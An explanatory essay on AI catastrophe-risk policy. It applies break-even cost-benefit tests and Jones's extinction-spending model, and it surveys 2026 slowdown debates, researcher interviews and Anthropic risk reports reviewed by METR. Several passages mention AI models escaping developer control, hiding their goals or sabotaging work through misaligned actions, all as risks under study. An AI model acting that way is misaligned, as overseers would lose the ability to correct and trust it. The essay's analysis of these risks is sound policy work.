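Suppose a government can spend $10 billion a year on a measure that cuts by a tenth the yearly chance of a $10 trillion AI disaster. The measure pays for itself if the losses it prevents, on average, exceed its cost. The chance at which the two are equal is the break-even point:

break-even chance = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × damage)

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion a year and would cut the expected losses from a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. It is worth its cost if the yearly chance of disaster is above 1%, which is $10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $10 trillion). Someone who puts that chance at 2% expects the measure to prevent $20 billion in losses a year, and someone who puts it at 20% expects it to prevent $200 billion, so both should support it despite their tenfold disagreement. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% expects it to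 prevent only $1 billion a year and should oppose it.

Severity matters in the same way as probability. A person who thinks the disaster would cost $1 trillion should pay for the measure only if they think the disaster has at least a 10% chance of happening.

The test uses a yearly probability, but most published estimates cover longer periods. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median was a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, or about 0.3% a year if the risk is spread evenly. That is below the 1% break-even point, but that threshold assumes a $10 trillion loss, which is far too small for extinction. Even at $1 million per life, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be a loss of $8,200 trillion, which would lower the break-even point to about 0.0012% a year. The median skeptic's estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is about 0.0016% a year, so the skeptic should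 also support the measure if it removes a tenth of the risk.

### When a large disagreement makes no difference

One participant in that project saw no policy difference between a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death. This is right for any measure whose break-even probability is below 1% or above 25%, but wrong for those in between. The next table uses made-up measures against the same $10 trillion disaster.

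| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even chance | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $50 million | 1% | 0.05% | People at 0.1%, 2% and 20% |
| Safety research and testing | $10 billion | 10% | 1% | People at 2% and 20% |
| Slowing AI development | $500 billion | 50% | 10% | People at 20% |

The more burdensome a measure is relative to the risk it removes, the more precise the risk estimate has to be. Policymakers can decide to set up incident reporting without knowing whether the chance of severe harm is 2% or 20%, but they need to know this to decide whether to slow AI development.

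A measure can also increase another risk. If the research program raised the yearly chance of a $10 trillion war by 0.05 percentage points, that would add $5 billion a year to its cost, and the break-even point would rise to 1.5%.

When budgets are limited, the chance of disaster must be even higher to justify choosing the AI program. Suppose the same $10 billion could instead prevent $30 billion of ordinary fraud. The AI program is then the better choice only for people who put the chance of disaster above 3%. The person who estimates 2% and the person who estimates 20% both think the program is worth its cost, but the first would spend the money on preventing fraud and the second would spend it on AI.

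Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think the usual argument, based on the vast number of future people, goes too far because it would also justify sacrifices too extreme for a democratic government to impose on people alive now. If they are right, people who disagree about the moral weight of future generations can still agree on a large increase in spending, though they might disagree about how large it should be.

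### How much to spend against extinction

The economist Charles Jones's model, which earlier gave a best budget of 15.8% of GDP, replaces the yes-or-no question with one about amounts. At the best level of spending:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the extinction risk that remains. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With values that Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so the best budget is a little under 2% of GDP.

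The full model also specifies how the risk falls as spending (x) rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The extinction risk starts at δ₀, which is 1% in the main case. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of that risk, set at one half, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones chose α so that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction.

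Jones gives results for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The other results in the table come from solving the same equation for different risks, with everything else unchanged.

| Extinction risk over ten years | Best yearly budget, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0% |
| 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 46% |

Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%. Raising the risk from 0.1% to 1% increases the best budget from nothing to nearly a sixth of the economy, while raising it from 2% to 20% only doubles the budget. In this model, a tenfold disagreement therefore matters much more between people with low estimates than between people with high ones. The top and bottom rows use the medians from the adversarial collaboration, but those forecasts covered the period to 2100, so the table overstates what either group would want to spend over the next decade.

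The same skeptic should support the $10 billion program above but spend nothing under Jones's model, mainly because the two calculations assume different amounts of risk reduction per dollar. In Jones's model, removing a tenth of the total risk takes about a third of a year's US GDP, or roughly $900 billion a year for ten years, which is about 90 times the cost of the hypothetical program. Nobody has measured how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and two people who agree on the risk could reasonably differ by a factor of 90 in their estimates.

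To allow for such uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including any extinction risk from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. When the range for the risk was extended to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations with a best budget of zero fell to 13%. These averages depend on the ranges and on Jones's treatment of every level of effectiveness, from useless to nearly perfect, as equally likely, which is a convenient assumption not based on data.

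Jones also assumes that AI will be developed. In an earlier paper, he asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for faster growth, and found that it could be quite high if AI also helps people live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension on an effective altruism forum, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows for some economic growth without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because deploying AI now is no longer the only way to get its benefits.

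### Extreme tails and climate policy

Economists had a similar argument about climate change. In 2009 Martin Weitzman argued that the small chance of extreme warming could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, a result he called the dismal theorem. The result depends on how fast the probability falls, compared with how fast the damage grows, as warming becomes more extreme.

Suppose welfare is −1 ÷ c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. (Jones's model uses the same curve.) If a disaster cuts consumption to a tenth, the loss is 9 units. At a hundredth the loss is 99, and at a thousandth it is 999, so each step is about ten times worse than the last. If each step is a fifth as likely as the last, it adds twice as much expected harm, and the total grows without limit. If each is a twentieth as likely, it adds half as much, and the total is finite.

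Weitzman thought the probability distribution for future warming has a thicker tail than a bell curve, because scientists have few past cases from which to estimate how far temperatures could depart from the central forecast. If he is right, an analyst who uses only the central forecast, or cuts off the worst outcomes for convenience, leaves out most of the expected harm.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard models of the climate and the economy, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, in which the tail is thick enough and the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the worst possible loss is finite, so is the expected loss. Nordhaus doubted that societies value catastrophe in the way the theorem requires, because nobody would give up nearly everything to remove a tiny chance of an asteroid impact. He also pointed out that people can learn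 as the planet warms and change policy before the worst happens.

A cap on the loss, such as a value for civilization or for a human life, removes the infinity, which Weitzman did not take literally. He argued that the answer then depends on the cap and on the shape of the tail, and that there is little evidence about either.

Nordhaus was right that an unlimited loss can't guide policy, because it would justify unlimited spending on AI, asteroids and pandemics, with no way to choose between them. But Weitzman's weaker claim, that the answer depends heavily on where losses are capped, still holds and applies with some force to AI. On the line through the LEAP panel's medians for rapid progress, the probability falls by only 30% for each tenfold rise in deaths, so expected deaths are finite only because the world's population is. Jones's model caps the loss at $10 million per life, and halving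 that cap roughly halves the budget.

The argument about learning applies less easily to AI than to climate change. Warming builds up over decades and can be measured with thermometers, whereas AI capabilities can change a great deal in a year. A catastrophe that left nobody able to correct it would also provide no chance to learn. People who expect smaller AI disasters to come first will agree with Nordhaus on this point.

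### Policies that both sides support

In April 2025, two essays set out rival expectations about AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon far surpass people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

Their most ambitious policies differ as one would expect. In July 2026, Kokotajlo and Larsen's organization, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first, meaning defenses and institutions that limit the damage no matter who builds the technology. They warned that restricting AI to a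 few trusted developers would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Both groups worry about concentrated power, but only the AI Futures Project wants to slow research.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Yet in July 2025, some authors from both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. The table compares the two groups, using the statement for every row except the last.

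| Policy | *AI 2027* authors | *Normal Technology* authors |
|---|---|---|
| Audits, published safety measures, protection for whistleblowers | Support | Support |
| Keeping current AI from controlling critical systems on its own | Support | Support |
| Technical expertise in government | Support | Support |
| Watching for secret, rapid AI progress | Support; expect automated research to speed progress sharply | Support; expect real-world bottlenecks, but secrecy would prevent oversight |
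| Research on alignment | Essential, because other controls will fail against much stronger AI | Useful, along with other controls |
| Delaying superintelligence | Until 2040 | Resilience instead |

The break-even test explains most of the pattern. Audits and government expertise cost little and help in many possible futures, so they pass even if the probability of disaster is low. Delaying superintelligence for more than a decade would give up whatever good it could do in that time, so it passes only for people who think the danger is large and fairly near. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years, which would leave little to delay.

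Both groups also agreed that Narayanan and Kapoor's framework would have failed if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The statement's case for audits doesn't depend on that forecast, and faster progress would strengthen the case.

### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about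 catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every condition, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that one kind of worry doesn't push out the other in people's minds, at least for a few minutes. But participants could express as much concern as they liked about everything, and crowding out is most likely where people have to choose, as when a legislature has limited time or a research funder has a limited budget. Coleman and colleagues' study, described earlier, comes a little closer to testing such choices. It made people weigh extinction against other issues and found that their priorities hardly changed.

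The University College London survey that Karanam describes suggests that extinction is not AI researchers' main worry, despite years of headlines about it. The survey can't show what the researchers would have said without those headlines, or where their grant money went.

How much the two concerns compete also depends on the policy. A law that makes companies report serious incidents would reveal both a fraud epidemic and a model that escaped its developer's control. Research on whether an advanced model is hiding its goals does much less for someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm. In the budget example above, money for AI safety came out of money for fighting fraud, and the person who put the chance of disaster at 20% thought that was the right choice. People who object to that choice are disputing the estimate or the values behind the choice, and calling it a distraction doesn't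 address either.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

During 2026, slowing AI development went from a hypothetical policy to one that heads of AI companies asked for. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that progress, but did not ask for a slowdown. Developing the tools requires much less sacrifice than using them, so people who think a slowdown probably won't be necessary can still want the option.

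In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew over 110 million views, and many people learned for the first time that researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning but called the risk from present models low and was worried about future ones.

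On September 12, Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown in AI development so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead or chair rival AI developers, agreed within hours (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). President Trump refused on the grounds that the United States leads China and "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Chinese critics called the proposal a Cold War tactic, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

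Trump's answer is about how bad losing the race would be, and it gives no probability of catastrophe. A person could agree with him and still accept a fairly high estimate of extinction risk. The companies faced the same problem. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who felt unable to slow down alone and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone.

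*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to analyze this choice for a developer that could let AI start improving itself while another party faces the same decision. A made-up, simplified version shows how estimates of the danger affect the choice. Two countries each decide whether to race or slow down. The chance of a catastrophe that ruins both is 10% if both race, 9% if only one does and 2% if neither does. Falling behind is 5% as bad as the catastrophe, and getting ahead is an equally large gain. The table gives each country's expected harm in hundredths of a catastrophe. A negative number is a net gain.

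| Your choice and your rival's | Catastrophe risk of 10% if both race | Catastrophe risk of 1% if both race |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10 | 1 |
| You slow down, your rival races | 14 | 5.9 |
| You race, your rival slows down | 4 | −4.1 |
| Both slow down | 2 | 0.2 |

In both columns, slowing down together is better than racing together, and slowing down alone is the worst choice. At 10%, a country that trusts its rival to slow down does best by slowing down too (2 is less than 4). At 1%, it does better by racing, whatever its rival does. With these numbers, the better response to a rival that slows down changes at about 7%. Two governments that both accepted the 10% figure would mainly need assurance that the other was keeping its word, while governments that accepted 1% would need an agreement with penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking it.

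Real agreements would be harder than the table suggests, because the several countries and companies involved disagree about the risk and can't easily see what rivals are doing inside their data centers. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an AI slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin explains why the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. A very low chance of success shrinks an agreement's expected benefit and raises its break-even point, even for someone who is very worried.

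Opinion surveys from the same months mix these judgments. Hendrix reports that in five national polls, 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) describes a survey published in November in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could give that answer because they see a 30% chance of extinction, because they see a 1% chance and think slowing down has few downsides, or because they worry about jobs and misinformation. The result is therefore consistent with the London survey.

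The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey question closer to the break-even test, which made national security experts weigh the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe against global leadership in AI. A majority put the risk at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of that leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, supported the survey, but one might expect the former officials and retired officers who responded to put leadership first.

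### Agreeing on the danger and splitting over red lines

People can give the same danger top priority and still want different rules. Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would amplify other risks, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

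But they disagreed about red lines, which are limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crossed them. Some objected that a limit precise enough to enforce, such as a score on a test, would stop tracking the danger it was meant to capture. Others thought checking compliance would be extremely difficult or require unacceptable surveillance. Timing was also a problem, since a limit could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

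Almost all the researchers favored transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its own research. Transparency matters more if the best models stay inside companies, which 17 of the 25 expected. It is less burdensome than a ban and would also help settle how dangerous automated research is, but it doesn't stop anyone from doing that research. A researcher who expects dangerous progress within months may think a report would arrive too late to act on.

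These numbers describe a small and partly self-selected group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and recruited ten of the 25 interviewees through personal connections and recommendations. Field identified the themes alone, no second person checked them, and Claude sorted the researchers' positions into categories. The interviews are better evidence for the reasons people gave than for how common each view is.

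### What a "low" risk rating leaves open

AI companies also rate the danger of their own models, usually in words rather than numbers. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence might still support "very low".

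METR has reviewed several of these claims. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its rating of the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* gave a best guess that the new "low" rating was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

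The ratings "low" and "very low" don't specify a probability, so nobody can compare them with a break-even point. A "low" risk of a $10 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $1 billion a year if "low" means an annual chance of one in 10,000, and $100 billion a year if it means one in 100. Anthropic and a regulator could therefore agree that the risk is "low" but disagree about whether the company should spend another $10 billion on safeguards.

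The reason for the rating matters as much as the rating. A model that is safe because of good safeguards might stay safe as it becomes more capable. If it is safe because it can't yet do much harm, the rating is weak evidence that its successor will be safe. This is why Hubinger can consistently think present models carry little risk and still want to slow the development of the next ones. METR's finding also implies that, even after a favorable review, someone has to repeat the assessment for each substantially more capable model, preferably before the company starts using it internally.
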